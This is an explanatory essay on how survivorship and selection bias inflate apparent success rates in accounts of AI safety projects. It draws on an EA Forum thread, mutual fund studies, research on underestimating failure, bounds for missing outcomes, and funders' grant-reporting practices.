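# Survivorship and selection effects in accounts of AI safety's impact

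## Who writes the history of AI safety projects, and who is missing from it

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropists, who pay for much of this work, want to know how often it succeeds, and so do people considering a career in it. Most of the available answers come from impact narratives, which are accounts, usually retrospective, of how a piece of work changed what happened. The people who write them tend to work at organisations that still exist and to write about projects that went well.

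That habit produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the outcome affects which cases an observer sees. Survivorship bias is the selection effect in which only the cases that lasted or succeeded remain visible. If grantees lost touch with their funders at random, the ones who stayed in touch would still give a fair picture, only a less precise one. The picture becomes distorted when people whose projects failed are more likely to lose touch.

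### A forum question and its three examples

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many funders and researchers in AI safety came out of it. On 26 April 2022, in a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, titled *How many EAs failed in high risk, high reward projects?*, mariushobbhahn (2022) asked why most of the founders they knew were "doing quite well" when the movement encouraged high-risk projects and told people to expect failure. The examples were SBF, Anthropic and Alvea. mariushobbhahn suggested that the risk of failure might be lower than people thought, that they might know only the winners, that it might be too early to judge, or that people with the right mindset and support might succeed more often than expected.

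SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Many in the movement expected his fortune to fund its causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than seven months after the post. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (Associated Press, 2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, the trial judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. The appeals court said he had been spending customers' money while assuring them it was safe, so part of the success that outsiders admired was not real.

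Alvea was a biotechnology start-up that set out in late 2021 to develop a DNA vaccine against the Omicron variant of COVID-19. In May 2022, a month after the question, the foundation then named Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million investment in the company, according to its grant page *Alvea*. The vaccine reached a first clinical trial in under six months, but early efficacy results were disappointing and the company dropped it. Funding then became scarce, later product ideas were not strong enough, and in November 2023 the executives announced that they were closing the company and returning the remaining money to investors. A co-founder, Kyle Fish (2023), gives this history in *Alvea’s Story, Wins, and Challenges*.

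Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the only one of the three that works on AI. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on course to develop AI safely. In November 2026 Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, including private placements, in a share offering that valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Its valuation was about $1.75 trillion by the close of the first day's trading, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. Anthropic has been a great commercial success, but its founders' stated concern was safety, and its share price does not measure whether AI became any safer because they left OpenAI.

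If staying in business is the test, the list went from three successes out of three in April 2022 to one out of three by November 2023. These figures can't be used to estimate a success rate, since one person picked the names from memory, but the list illustrates two separate faults. Its author could not think of ambitious projects that had failed, although people soon named plenty in the replies, and counted three ventures as successes while their outcomes were still open. Adding the missing failures would have corrected only the first fault, because it would still have taken time to learn how the three ventures turned out.

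### The terms a fair count needs

Farnam Street's *Survivorship Bias* opens with Cicero's story about Diagoras, a Greek who doubted that the gods looked after anyone. A friend showed him paintings of sailors who had prayed and been saved from drowning. Diagoras asked where the paintings were of those who had prayed and drowned. The story suits AI safety well because a retrospective, like those paintings, needs a survivor who can pay for it.

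Diagoras was asking for the denominator, which is the full set of attempts, including failures and attempts whose outcomes are unknown. The base rate of success is the share of those attempts that met a stated standard. In Farnam Street's example, the base rate for a bet on a single number at roulette is one in 38, or 2.63 per cent, which anyone can work out by counting the pockets. No one can find the rate for AI safety projects by inspecting them before they start, so somebody has to list the attempts, follow each one up, and say in advance what would count as success.

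KarolinaSarek replied to the forum question on behalf of Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that was then helping to start about five charities a year. The programme estimated that, of every five, two matched or beat the most cost-effective charities in their fields, two made progress but stayed small or had unclear value, and one closed within two years without significant impact. The success rate is therefore 40 per cent if success means excellence and 80 per cent if it means still being open. These were not AI safety projects, and the programme was assessing its own results. Still, the figures suggest that the puzzle has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one. Outright collapse may be fairly rare, with a large middle group of projects that achieve something modest and that no one would call failures.

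Even a perfect count of successes would not measure counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. If a grant pays for a paper and another group was about to publish the same result, the project meets its goal but changes little. Alvea's counterfactual impact is harder to judge. Fish expects that the company's greatest long-term effect may be the growth of the people who worked there, several of whom went on to other work in biosecurity and to AI governance. That may well be right, but nobody can observe what the same people would have learned in other jobs. Their growth is also a different achievement from the one the company set out to deliver, and readers who accept such substitutes after the fact will count very few projects as failures.

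### Who does the work, and who has time to write about it

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It entered the field in 2015, when few other philanthropists were active and it was far from obvious what would help. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it therefore paid for academic research, new policy institutions and the training of specialists, and gave grantees wide freedom. It now also supports tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models, technical safeguards, think tanks, journalism and fellowships.

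Two other funders come up often. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals working on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which recommenders advise wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

The money goes to training programmes, small nonprofits and independent researchers. Training programmes typically pair people early in their careers with experienced mentors for a few months. Small nonprofits do research, test models or work on policy, often with a handful of staff and a year or two of funding. Independent researchers have no employer and live from grant to grant. Safety teams inside AI companies also do a good deal of the technical work, but their employers pay for it and decide what outsiders may learn about it.

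Organisations and independent researchers have very different reasons for writing about their results. A large funder has communications staff and wants to persuade other donors to join. Berger and Oehlsen, who were leaders of the funder they described, end their essay by calling many promising efforts underfunded and announcing a further instalment on why new funders matter. AI companies also have ample staff, and they have a product to sell. Training programmes must attract applicants and money for each new round, so they have reason to publicise what their alumni go on to do. A nonprofit has the same incentive while it is raising funds, but when it closes it loses both the incentive and its staff. An independent researcher whose project came to nothing may owe the funder a short private report, but has little to gain from publishing one.

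Most of the people best equipped to write this history therefore need it to be favorable, though that does not make their accounts false.

### Five filters between an attempt and the record

Attempted AI safety projects pass through several stages before they can appear in an account of the field's impact, and some drop out at each stage. These losses compound, so even modest ones can lead to a large overstatement of success.

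The first reason people are missing from the record is that they had no funding. In 2017 one person who later replied to the forum question quit a job to study machine learning alone, roughly following a curriculum that Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, had outlined on a podcast. After a year, the person had applied to OpenAI, the research group Ought and perhaps a couple of other AI safety organisations without receiving an offer, and went back to web development, burned out. Asked later for lessons, the person advised others to apply for funding as soon as possible and not to use up their savings. A count based on grants would leave out that year, and a count based on job applications would include it only if the employers had kept and shared their lists of applicants.

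The next filter is whether a project gets finished. Another respondent had tried to make recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on sites such as YouTube, serve their users better. This person was the only developer on the project, burned out, and went through unemployment and homelessness. Work that stops in this way leaves no final result for anyone to cite. Projects that ought to have stopped can also pass the filter. Jonas Vollmer, who helped found a fundraising project among poker players, listed it in the same thread as a failure although it had raised $25 million for charity. He thought its staff could have achieved more elsewhere. His successor eventually ended the project, which an outside observer would have considered a success for most of its life.

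Accounts of failure also depend on someone being willing to publish them. A respondent named Justis admitted to several failures and to an instinct against posting the comment at all, in case it made further failure more likely. Some accounts come from outsiders, such as the evaluations of EA Ventures, the Pareto Fellowship and EA Grants by a user who judged all three to be failed projects and wrote under the name AnonymousEAForumAccount. Alvea shows how favorable conditions have to be before insiders write at length. The company stopped while it still had money, its leaders parted on good enough terms for a second co-founder to endorse the account, and they wanted others to learn from it. Even so, Fish warned readers not to take his list of the company's challenges as an explanation of why it closed, so readers of one of the franker accounts of failure in this literature still don't learn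 exactly why the company closed.

Published accounts of failed projects can still go unnoticed. Several projects that respondents named in April 2022, such as the medical research company MetaMed, already had public post-mortems (written accounts, usually by the people involved, of why a project ended or failed), which the person asking had evidently not come across. Later success can also hide an earlier failure. In *EA needs to understand its “failures” better*, a follow-up post a month later, mariushobbhahn (2022) mentioned having only just learned that the research organisation Rethink Priorities was its founders' second attempt. The story of how Anthropic began, by contrast, reaches a wide public whenever the company makes news, as in WKNO's coverage of the share offering.

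The last filter is who gets asked, since surveys, interviews and conference panels reach people who are still involved. The follow-up post described people who had "silently left" the movement because they felt like failures, and whom the author never met because they did not come to its conferences. The forum question had the same limitation, since only someone still reading the EA Forum could answer it. It drew nine answers. Five described the respondent's own failures, and two of those five concerned AI. These answers show that unrecorded failures exist, but there are far too few to estimate how common they are.

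Some of the missing cases will be successes. A researcher may stop reporting to a funder because a company has hired her, and a policy adviser may have changed a law but be unable to take credit for it. A list of past projects would help to show how many of the missing cases are like these, and people in the movement have asked for one more than once. Michael Dickens (2022), in *What are some high-EV but failed EA projects?*, collected examples of projects that had looked worthwhile in expectation but had not worked out, including months of his own research that he judged nearly useless because of its flaws. *What are the most ambitious EA projects that failed?*, another forum thread, asked for a list, meant to be comprehensive, of failed, successful and abandoned projects. In the replies to Dickens's question, Guy Raveh proposed comparing the chances of success that grantmakers assign to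 projects with the share that actually succeed. mariushobbhahn wanted someone, possibly Open Philanthropy, to keep a register of attempts, with a private version for people who did not want their failures made public, and said that such a register might already exist in private but did not know whom to contact to add an entry.

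## How selective visibility raises the apparent success rate

Until someone compiles a full list of attempts, nobody can say how many of the missing projects failed. It is still possible to work out how much they could matter. Let s be the true success rate, a the chance that an observer sees a given success, and b the chance that the observer sees a given failure. Out of N attempts, Ns succeed, and the observer sees about Nsa of those. The other N(1 − s) fail, and the observer sees about N(1 − s)b of those. Dividing the successes seen by everything seen makes N cancel out:

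apparent success rate = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Take an invented example in which 20 of 100 projects succeed, and an observer sees 90 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures. The observer sees 18 successes and 24 failures, so the apparent success rate is 18 out of 42, or 43 per cent, more than double the true rate of 20 per cent.

The effect is easier to see in odds, the number of successes for each failure. The true odds here are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the apparent odds are 18 to 24, or 0.75. The apparent odds are the true odds multiplied by a/b, the share of successes seen divided by the share of failures seen, which is 3 here. Because only this ratio matters, an observer who saw 9 per cent of successes and 3 per cent of failures would also expect an apparent success rate of 43 per cent, from a tenth as many cases. Collecting more cases therefore does not correct the estimate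 unless failures become easier to find relative to successes.

| True success rate | Apparent rate if a/b = 1.5 | Apparent rate if a/b = 3 | Apparent rate if a/b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

Selective visibility inflates the success rate most, proportionally, when successes are rare. When a/b is 3, a true rate of 5 per cent appears nearly three times as high, while a true rate of 50 per cent appears one and a half times as high.

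The ratios at successive filters multiply, so several small biases can produce a large one. If successes were 25 per cent more likely than failures to get through each of the five filters between an attempt and the public record, they would be 1.25 to the fifth power, or about 3.05, times as likely to get through all five. A true success rate of 20 per cent would then appear to be 43 per cent.

No one has published a figure for a/b in AI safety, but research on other groups gives some reason to expect it to exceed 1. *Hidden failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) reports five studies with 1,238 people, who were less willing to share what they had learned from failure than from success, even when the failure contained more information. Teachers showed the same reluctance about their own work. The ratio can also fall below 1, for instance when successful policy work has to stay confidential,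 which makes the apparent rate too low. If a/b lies anywhere between 1 and 5, an apparent success rate of 43 per cent implies a true rate between 13 and 43 per cent.

### What closures add

Many accounts of a field cover only the organisations that are still open. For illustration, if 15 per cent of organisations close each year, 85 per cent of a founding cohort remains after one year, 72 per cent after two and 44 per cent after five. An account written after five years that covers only open organisations therefore omits more than half of the cohort.

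If closure were unrelated to success, the remaining 44 per cent would still be a fair sample. Suppose instead that 20 of 100 organisations are doing what they set out to do and close at 5 per cent a year, while the other 80 close at 18 per cent a year. After five years about 45 are still open, and 34 per cent of those are successful. After ten years about 23 are open, and 52 per cent of those are successful, even though no organisation has improved.

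The success rate is inflated further when closed organisations are left out and unsuccessful ones are also less likely to be heard of. An author who looks only at the organisations still open after five years, and who hears of 90 per cent of the successful ones and 30 per cent of the others, would put the success rate at 61 per cent when only 20 per cent of those founded had succeeded. The remedy is to list the organisations at the start of the period and follow every one, including those that close.

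### Mutual funds as a measured case

Investment research has some of the best measurements of survivorship bias, because mutual funds publish their returns and databases keep records of many defunct funds. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) uses monthly records for all known diversified US equity funds from 1962 to 1995. Of these 2,071 funds, 1,346 were still operating at the end of the period. On average, 3.6 per cent disappeared each year, mostly through mergers, and the funds that disappeared had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year.

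Carhart and colleagues compared the average returns of surviving funds and all funds over every possible sample period. Leaving out the funds that had disappeared inflated the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 points in five-year samples and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Over the full 34 years, surviving funds seemed to beat the average fund of their type by 1.30 per cent a year, compared with 0.24 per cent for the complete sample.

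The bias grows with time for a slightly different reason than in the cohort example. Funds tend to close after several poor years, rarely after just one. A bad return early in the period has had more chances to contribute to a closure than one in the final year, so a survivors-only record overstates returns most in its early years. Longer samples contain more of these early years, which increases the bias. The growth slows once bad returns in nearly all the sample's years have had every chance to contribute to a closure.

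Other estimates vary with the funds and the method. An earlier paper of the same title by Carhart (1997) lists three, of 0.8 per cent a year, 1.4 per cent a year, and between zero and two per cent. The last comes from Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996). Their paper, *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund in its source that existed at the end of 1976, and when a fund merged, it used the terms of the merger to work out what investors received. A fair count of AI safety projects would have to track them in the same way. Carhart and colleagues point out a weakness in this method. Funds that existed in 1976 had already survived for some time, and they disappeared at a rate of only 2.3 per cent a year. A count of AI safety organisations that started from an old directory would have the same weakness, since the directory would omit groups that had folded before it was compiled.

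More recent data allow a and b to be calculated directly. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* covers 4,102 actively managed US equity funds between 1991 and 2020, of which 1,557 survived. Dimensional sells funds itself, so it has an interest in how investors judge its competitors. It calculated each fund's alpha, the return left after accounting for known drivers of returns, and found a reliably positive alpha in 4.5 per cent of the survivors but only 2.4 per cent of all the funds. That is about 70 successful funds among the survivors and 98 overall. A successful fund therefore had about a 71 per cent chance of surviving to 2020, and any other fund about a 37 per cent chance, so a/b was about 1.9. The 2.4 per cent for all funds is also below the 3.2 per cent that Dimensional would expect from luck alone.

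The size of the bias found in fund studies does not carry over to AI safety. Funds have monthly returns and share one measure of success, while a research project may have no agreed measure, and nobody has to publish its results. The fund studies do show that the bias can be large enough to change a conclusion even when the records are unusually good. Carhart and colleagues could find no returns for 53 of their vanished funds, so they expected their own estimates to be too small.

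### Whether readers correct for what they don't see

Evidence suggests that readers mostly don't allow for enough of the failures missing from a biased record, which makes the bias more harmful. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler et al., 2025) compared people's estimates of how often things go wrong with the real figures in more than 30 areas of life. The public was aware of only about a third of species extinctions, and people's estimates of the number of weapons that get past airport security were about a fifth of the true figure.

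The project involved about 3,000 participants (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong*). According to a post on Barry Ritholtz's investment blog, also titled *The Failure Gap*, failure occurred about 61 per cent of the time on average, and participants guessed 41 per cent. By the visibility formula, they answered roughly as if they had seen successes 2.25 times as readily as failures and made no correction. This translation is loose because it treats an average over many different subjects as a single rate. Cautious guessing near the middle of the scale can't fully explain the gap, since it would have produced answers close to 50 per cent.

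To find out why people underestimate failure, Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues searched about 2.4 million news articles, along with social media and online reviews, and found that these sources underreport failures relative to how often they happen. They then controlled what participants read. Participants' estimates became less accurate when the material played down failure and more accurate when it showed the true proportion of failures. According to Ritholtz's post, glowing reviews of a painkiller in one case cut people's estimates of how often it doesn't work from 30 per cent to 7 per cent, when the actual figure was 52 per cent.

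The experiments suggest that people judge how common failure is largely from what they happen to read. They leave open whether readers correct slightly for the failures they don't see or not at all. The participants came mostly from Western, educated populations, and the samples Kara-Yakoubian describes were online volunteers, voters, educators and workplace managers. Grantmakers may do better because they have watched some of their own grants fail, or worse because they hear mainly from grantees who want their grants renewed. On sexual misconduct, which the #MeToo movement had made easier to discuss publicly, people's usual underestimate of how common the problem is shrank or even reversed. That result is encouraging for anyone who wants AI safety organisations to publish more post-mortems.

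### Why copying the winners can mislead

Even if the true success rate were known, imitating the successful projects could still be a mistake, because the rate doesn't show what caused their success. Suppose that 15 of 20 successful projects had a founder who ignored expert advice, and so did 60 of the 80 that failed. The share is 75 per cent in both groups, so founders who ignored advice succeeded no more often than those who didn't. Someone who studied only the 20 successes could not discover this and might conclude that ignoring experts helps.

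Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that risky practices can appear to improve performance among surviving organisations even when they have no such effect across all organisations. Risky practices tend to lead to very good or very bad results, while cautious ones lead to results near the average. The organisations that do very badly close or change course, and information about what they tried becomes scarce. Observers then see the more successful of the organisations that took risks and most of the cautious ones.

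The idea came to Denrell at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs, according to Krakovsky's (2004) article for Stanford's business school. The speaker praised them for persisting after early setbacks and winning over sceptics. Denrell thought a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, because only someone persistent and persuasive can keep a bad idea going long enough to lose a great deal of other people's money.

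In an invented example, one hundred teams follow a cautious strategy, and each produces 4 units of value. Another hundred follow a bold strategy; 20 of them produce 20 units each and 80 produce nothing. Both strategies average 4 units per team. An observer who sees 90 per cent of the teams that produced something and 30 per cent of those that produced nothing would see 90 cautious teams, averaging 4 units, and 42 bold teams, averaging 8.6. The bold strategy therefore appears to produce more than twice as much value per team. If each bold success produced only 15 units, the bold strategy would be worse, with a true average of 3, but it would still look better, with an observed average of 6.4. An observer who studied only the 20 best teams would see only bold ones.

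A collection of successful bold projects doesn't show that boldness helps, because it would look much the same if boldness did nothing or did moderate harm. Funders may still have good reason to back bold projects, particularly if the value of AI safety work is heavy-tailed, with a few projects producing most of it. Long survival is not a dependable sign of skill either. In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of the survivors first rose and then fell as selection continued, even though skill was unrelated to risk-taking.

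Finding the missing failures would solve only part of the problem. Denrell told Krakovsky that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Anyone comparing the strategies of successful and failed AI safety projects should therefore classify each project from documents that predate the result, such as grant applications.

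### Bounds for unknown outcomes

The visibility formula requires a guess about a and b. Someone who has a complete list of attempts, but doesn't know how all of them turned out, can do without the guess. Worst-case and best-case bounds are the success rates obtained by counting every unknown outcome first as a failure and then as a success. With n attempts, of which k are known successes and u have unknown outcomes:

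worst case = k / n

best case = (k + u) / n

If a list of 100 grants has 30 known successes, 30 known failures and 40 unknowns, the success rate is between 30 and 70 per cent. Dropping the unknowns would give 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent, which looks far more precise than the evidence allows. The unknowns should include every censored case, meaning any project whose final outcome isn't known yet because it is still running or has been lost from view. The same calculation works for LTFF grants with no published result and for graduates of training programmes who don't answer a survey.

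Statisticians have used such bounds since at least 1950, and the economist Charles Manski later popularised them in economics. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the general form. The overall rate is the rate among the observed cases, weighted by their share of the total, plus the rate among the missing cases, weighted by theirs. The data determine everything in that sum except the rate among the missing cases, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The gap between the bounds therefore equals the share of cases that are missing, which is 40 per cent in the example.

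Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* that the bounds become too wide to be of much use when many outcomes are missing. It is also hard to believe that all 40 silent grantees failed, or that all 40 succeeded. But the bounds are limits on what the data allow, not forecasts. Anyone who reports a narrower range has added information or an assumption, and readers need to know which.

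The usual assumption is that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, perhaps after matching them on size or subject. It reduces the range of 30 to 70 per cent to a single figure of 50 per cent. Manski points out that the data can never refute this assumption, because the evidence needed to test it is missing. He describes a general trade-off, the Law of Decreasing Credibility, in which stronger assumptions give sharper but less believable conclusions. A milder assumption, that silent grantees did no better than those who reported, gives a range of 30 to 50 per cent. This assumption is plausible for people who stopped writing because their work had stalled, but much less so for those who stopped because a company had hired them.

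Extra information is a better reason to narrow the range, and gathering it need not be expensive. Coppock and colleagues combine the bounds with double sampling, a method from survey research in which the researcher picks some of the missing cases at random and makes an intensive effort to trace them. Suppose a funder picks 20 of the 40 silent grantees and reaches 16, of whom 4 succeeded and 12 failed. The success rate among the 20 is then between 20 per cent, if the four it could not reach all failed, and 40 per cent, if they all succeeded. Applying those rates to all 40 silent grantees gives an overall rate of between 38 and 46 per cent. This narrows the range from 40 points to 8, although sampling only 20 people adds some random error.

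The funder has to choose at random which grantees to trace. If it contacted only those who were easy to find, people with current jobs in the field would dominate the sample. Coppock and colleagues also require that an outcome not depend on when or how the researcher asks about it. Grantees' outcomes may not meet that condition, since a project that looked like a failure after one year can look like a success after five, and a person may admit more in a private call than on a public form. The funder should ask everyone about the same date and apply the same standard of success.

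All of these methods start from a complete list of projects. If an unknown number of projects were never listed, the lowest possible success rate approaches zero and the highest approaches 100 per cent as the possible number of unlisted projects grows. A list of every grant, even without results, can therefore improve an estimate of the success rate more than a large collection of detailed success stories.

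## What funders publish about their grants, and what they keep private

Funders are the obvious source of such a list, because they have to record every grant to pay it. They also hear more than anyone else about what happened next, through phone calls, progress reports and requests for more money. They keep most of that information private, and what they publish overrepresents grants that went well. This can happen without anyone meaning to hide a failure.

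### Open Philanthropy's change of policy in 2018

When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started making grants, it expected to evaluate each one in depth and publish the results. In March 2018 it announced that it had dropped this plan (Davis 2018, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*). Staff would instead call grantees informally about every six months to ask what was working, what problems had come up and what they planned to do next, and would record "updates, lessons, and impact" internally.

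An update is a development that makes staff expect more or less impact from a grant than they did when they made it. Staff are usually unsure whether a grant will meet its objectives, so they generally count it as a positive update when one does. A lesson is a change in an investigator's ideas about how to give well. Davis expected most grants to yield no lessons, since the failure of a grant with a 50 per cent chance of working need not change anyone's mind. Impact means that a grant has made the world better or worse, but the threshold for recording it does not mention harm. Staff reserve the term for major milestones that they are reasonably confident did some good, at least in expectation, so a new paper or good press coverage is only an update.

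The main reason for the change was hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail and expecting a few large successes to make up for the rest. Davis argued that a funder working this way learns little from tracking each grant closely. Results were also hard to judge, because groups that build a field or campaign for a policy seldom have clear effects within the term of one grant, and few of them had plainly succeeded or failed.

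Davis illustrated the policy with seven examples, none of which concerned AI. Three were successes: a campaign on US monetary policy, a panel on biological threats, and corporate campaigns that won pledges from more than 200 US companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. One was a disappointment, a programme that aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers find seasonal work in the United States but helped only 58. The other three were renewals of grants that had produced no major news. Davis conceded that much or all of the egg campaigns' success may have been inevitable after the early pledges, which came before the funding. Davis also described clear results like the first four as the exception, so a selection in which they make up four of the seven examples is far from typical.

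From then on, Open Philanthropy would prioritize publishing especially informative results, such as unusually clear or large lessons and impact. The definitions apply to four kinds of result roughly as follows.

| What happened | Update | Lesson | Impact | Priority for publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long shot failed, as was likely | Small and negative | Usually none | None | Low |
| The grantee did the work, with no visible effect | Small or none | Usually none | None | Low |
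| The grant failed for a reason nobody had foreseen | Negative | Probably | None, unless it did harm | High if the lesson is clear |
| A long shot led to a major milestone | Large and positive | Possibly | Yes | High |

The rule favors successes when most grants are long shots, even though its wording is neutral and a failure that taught a clear lesson would satisfy it. Suppose staff give a grant a 10 per cent chance of working. Their estimate falls by 10 percentage points if it fails and rises by 90 if it works. If the odds are well judged, there will be nine failures for each success, and the nine small falls will offset the one large rise. A full record of such grants would consist mostly of minor disappointments, but a reader who saw only the large updates would see only the successes.

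If a funder wrote publicly about half of its successes and one in twenty of its failures, a/b in the visibility formula would be 10, and a true success rate of 20 per cent would appear to be 71 per cent. These proportions are invented, since Open Philanthropy has not published the real ones. Its rule makes sense for the purpose Davis gave, helping new philanthropists learn, but nobody can work out a success rate from the published cases because the rule selects which ones appear.

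### AI safety grantees in the annual reviews

The funder's annual reviews are impact narratives in which the organisation that chose the grants also chooses which results to describe. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, praises seven AI safety grantees or programmes. Four of them train researchers: MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the Astra Fellowship, LASR Labs and ERA-AI. The others are Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts progress in AI, BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, and Arcadia Impact, whose volunteers or staff engineers were designing model tests for the UK AI Security Institute. Berger names no AI safety grantee as a failure and does not give the number of AI safety grants, so readers cannot tell from the review how many grantees it omits.

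Under the 2018 definitions, much of the evidence for these seven would count as an update. A MATS graduate won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference, *The New York Times* praised Epoch AI, and BlueDot Impact made the shortlist for two education awards. These may well be signs of good work, but they are not the major milestones for which staff were supposed to reserve the word "impact".

Berger does criticise the funder itself. He writes that it spent too slowly on technical AI safety research, to which it committed roughly $50 million in 2024. He attributes this partly to trouble hiring senior staff and partly to "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending". This is an unusually direct negative judgement on a body of grants, but Berger does not identify the grants or say how many had disappointed. He also calls the year's progress on AI policy disappointing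 and wonders whether safety advocates had overstepped, again without naming any. The only grantee whose difficulties he describes, Development Innovation Ventures, works outside AI. Its work stopped because of turmoil at the US government's aid agency, and he calls its track record exceptional.

A year later, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the chief executive recalls that he had struggled for years to describe the funder's track record crisply, until staff compiled a short summary of its "biggest wins" before it changed its name. One of the five entries credits the funder with jump-starting the field of AI safety and security from 2015. It is easy to verify that the funder was early, but a list of wins cannot show whether the field would have grown anyway, with other donors or a few years later.

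The letter's main example from AI safety is MATS. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. MATS ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The letter also discloses that the chief executive's wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

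Coefficient Giving concludes from this history that many of its most important grantees did not look promising at first. That is believable, and it is a good reason not to judge small projects too early. A funder would have to look up the other small grants from the same period to learn how often a small, unpromising project turns into something like MATS.

Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. Most are too recent to judge, so for now they belong among the censored cases. There are enough of them for a useful count in a few years.

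Berger and Oehlsen's essay explains an approach and does not report results grant by grant, so it offers less to count. They list types of research they find valuable and say the funder has paid for some of it, but the list doesn't show which work came from grants. They sometimes identify grantees to show that the funder supports people who disagree. For example, the research organisation RAND found that the language models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack, while another funded group's results pointed the other way. Supporting both is a merit in a funder, but it doesn't show whether either grant succeeded.

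The public grants database is a better starting point than any of these documents, because it includes grants that an annual review would leave out. But Berger warned in 2025 that it gave an increasingly inaccurate picture, since it generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, the funder's main backer. Those donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money in 2024 and, going by the 2026 letter, about a fifth in 2025. Berger said the funder left their grants out because it did not want undue credit for other people's giving. He added that the funder might retire the database, which largely duplicated one kept by Good Ventures.

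### Payout reports and reapplications at EA Funds

EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, has been more open about its reasoning than about its results. Its payout reports explain why fund managers chose particular grants, sometimes in detail, but rarely cover what the grantees did afterward. In 2022 an anonymous critic, writing for a contest for criticism of effective altruism, found that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing a post-grant assessment. The critic relied almost entirely on public information, though EA Funds staff were among those who commented on drafts. The payout reports had also become less frequent by then, which one manager attributed to a large increase in the number of grants and a shortage of managers' time.

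The critic raised the subject again in 2024, almost certain that no one had published a retrospective analysis of EA Funds' grants since. Another forum user pointed to an outsider's scoring of about two dozen LTFF grants. The critic admitted not knowing about it but maintained that retrospective evaluation was still scarce. That seems right, given that the programme has made hundreds of grants.

That discussion had started with a single grant. In July 2022 the LTFF approved $100,000 for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of designing an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later a forum user searched for the game and found no trace of it. The fund manager who had evaluated the application replied that the creator did not seem to have done very much with the money, although the game might still come out, and that he probably would not make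 the grant again. The result became public because one sceptical outsider went looking for it. The same user claimed to have found many other weak grants but did not say how many. A critic looking for waste is as selective as a funder looking for successes, and neither is interested in ordinary grants.

The LTFF's approach to follow-up goes back at least to 2019, when a reader of a fund manager's detailed grant explanations asked him whether there was a plan for follow-ups and what success would look like for each grant. The manager liked the idea of following up, but said that the fund was short of time and that doing it well would take continuous contact with grantees. He had considered hiring someone half-time to do it. For the time being, he expected to evaluate past grants when grantees reapplied. He did not say in his reply what would count as success.

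Reviewing grantees when they reapply takes little extra work, because the manager has to study the application anyway, and the funding decision gives him a reason to do so carefully. He also expected good coverage, because he thought many grantees would apply again. But the method misses everyone who does not reapply, including people too embarrassed by the result to ask for more money, people who found a larger funder, and people who finished what they had set out to do.

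Suppose 50 of 100 grantees reapply and the manager judges that 35 of them did well. The success rate among the people he reviewed is 70 per cent, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 35 to 85 per cent, depending on how the other 50 did. The reviews also stay inside the application process, so an outsider would not learn even the 70 per cent figure.

By 2024 the LTFF was asking grantees for progress reports every six months, which should cover some people who never reapply. But grantees write these reports themselves, and the fund's managers described them mainly as an aid to judging future applications. One manager agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluation. He said it had commissioned some and been unhappy with the results, but he did not make clear whether the problem was the quality of the work or its findings.

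### Evaluations that exist but stay private

Some funders evaluate their grants more thoroughly than their publications suggest. In 2026 the head of MATS wrote in an EA Forum discussion that Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never published them. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees, but this was a guess. He would know about the studies of his own programme, though he also has an interest in readers believing that a careful funder examined it closely and continued to fund it.

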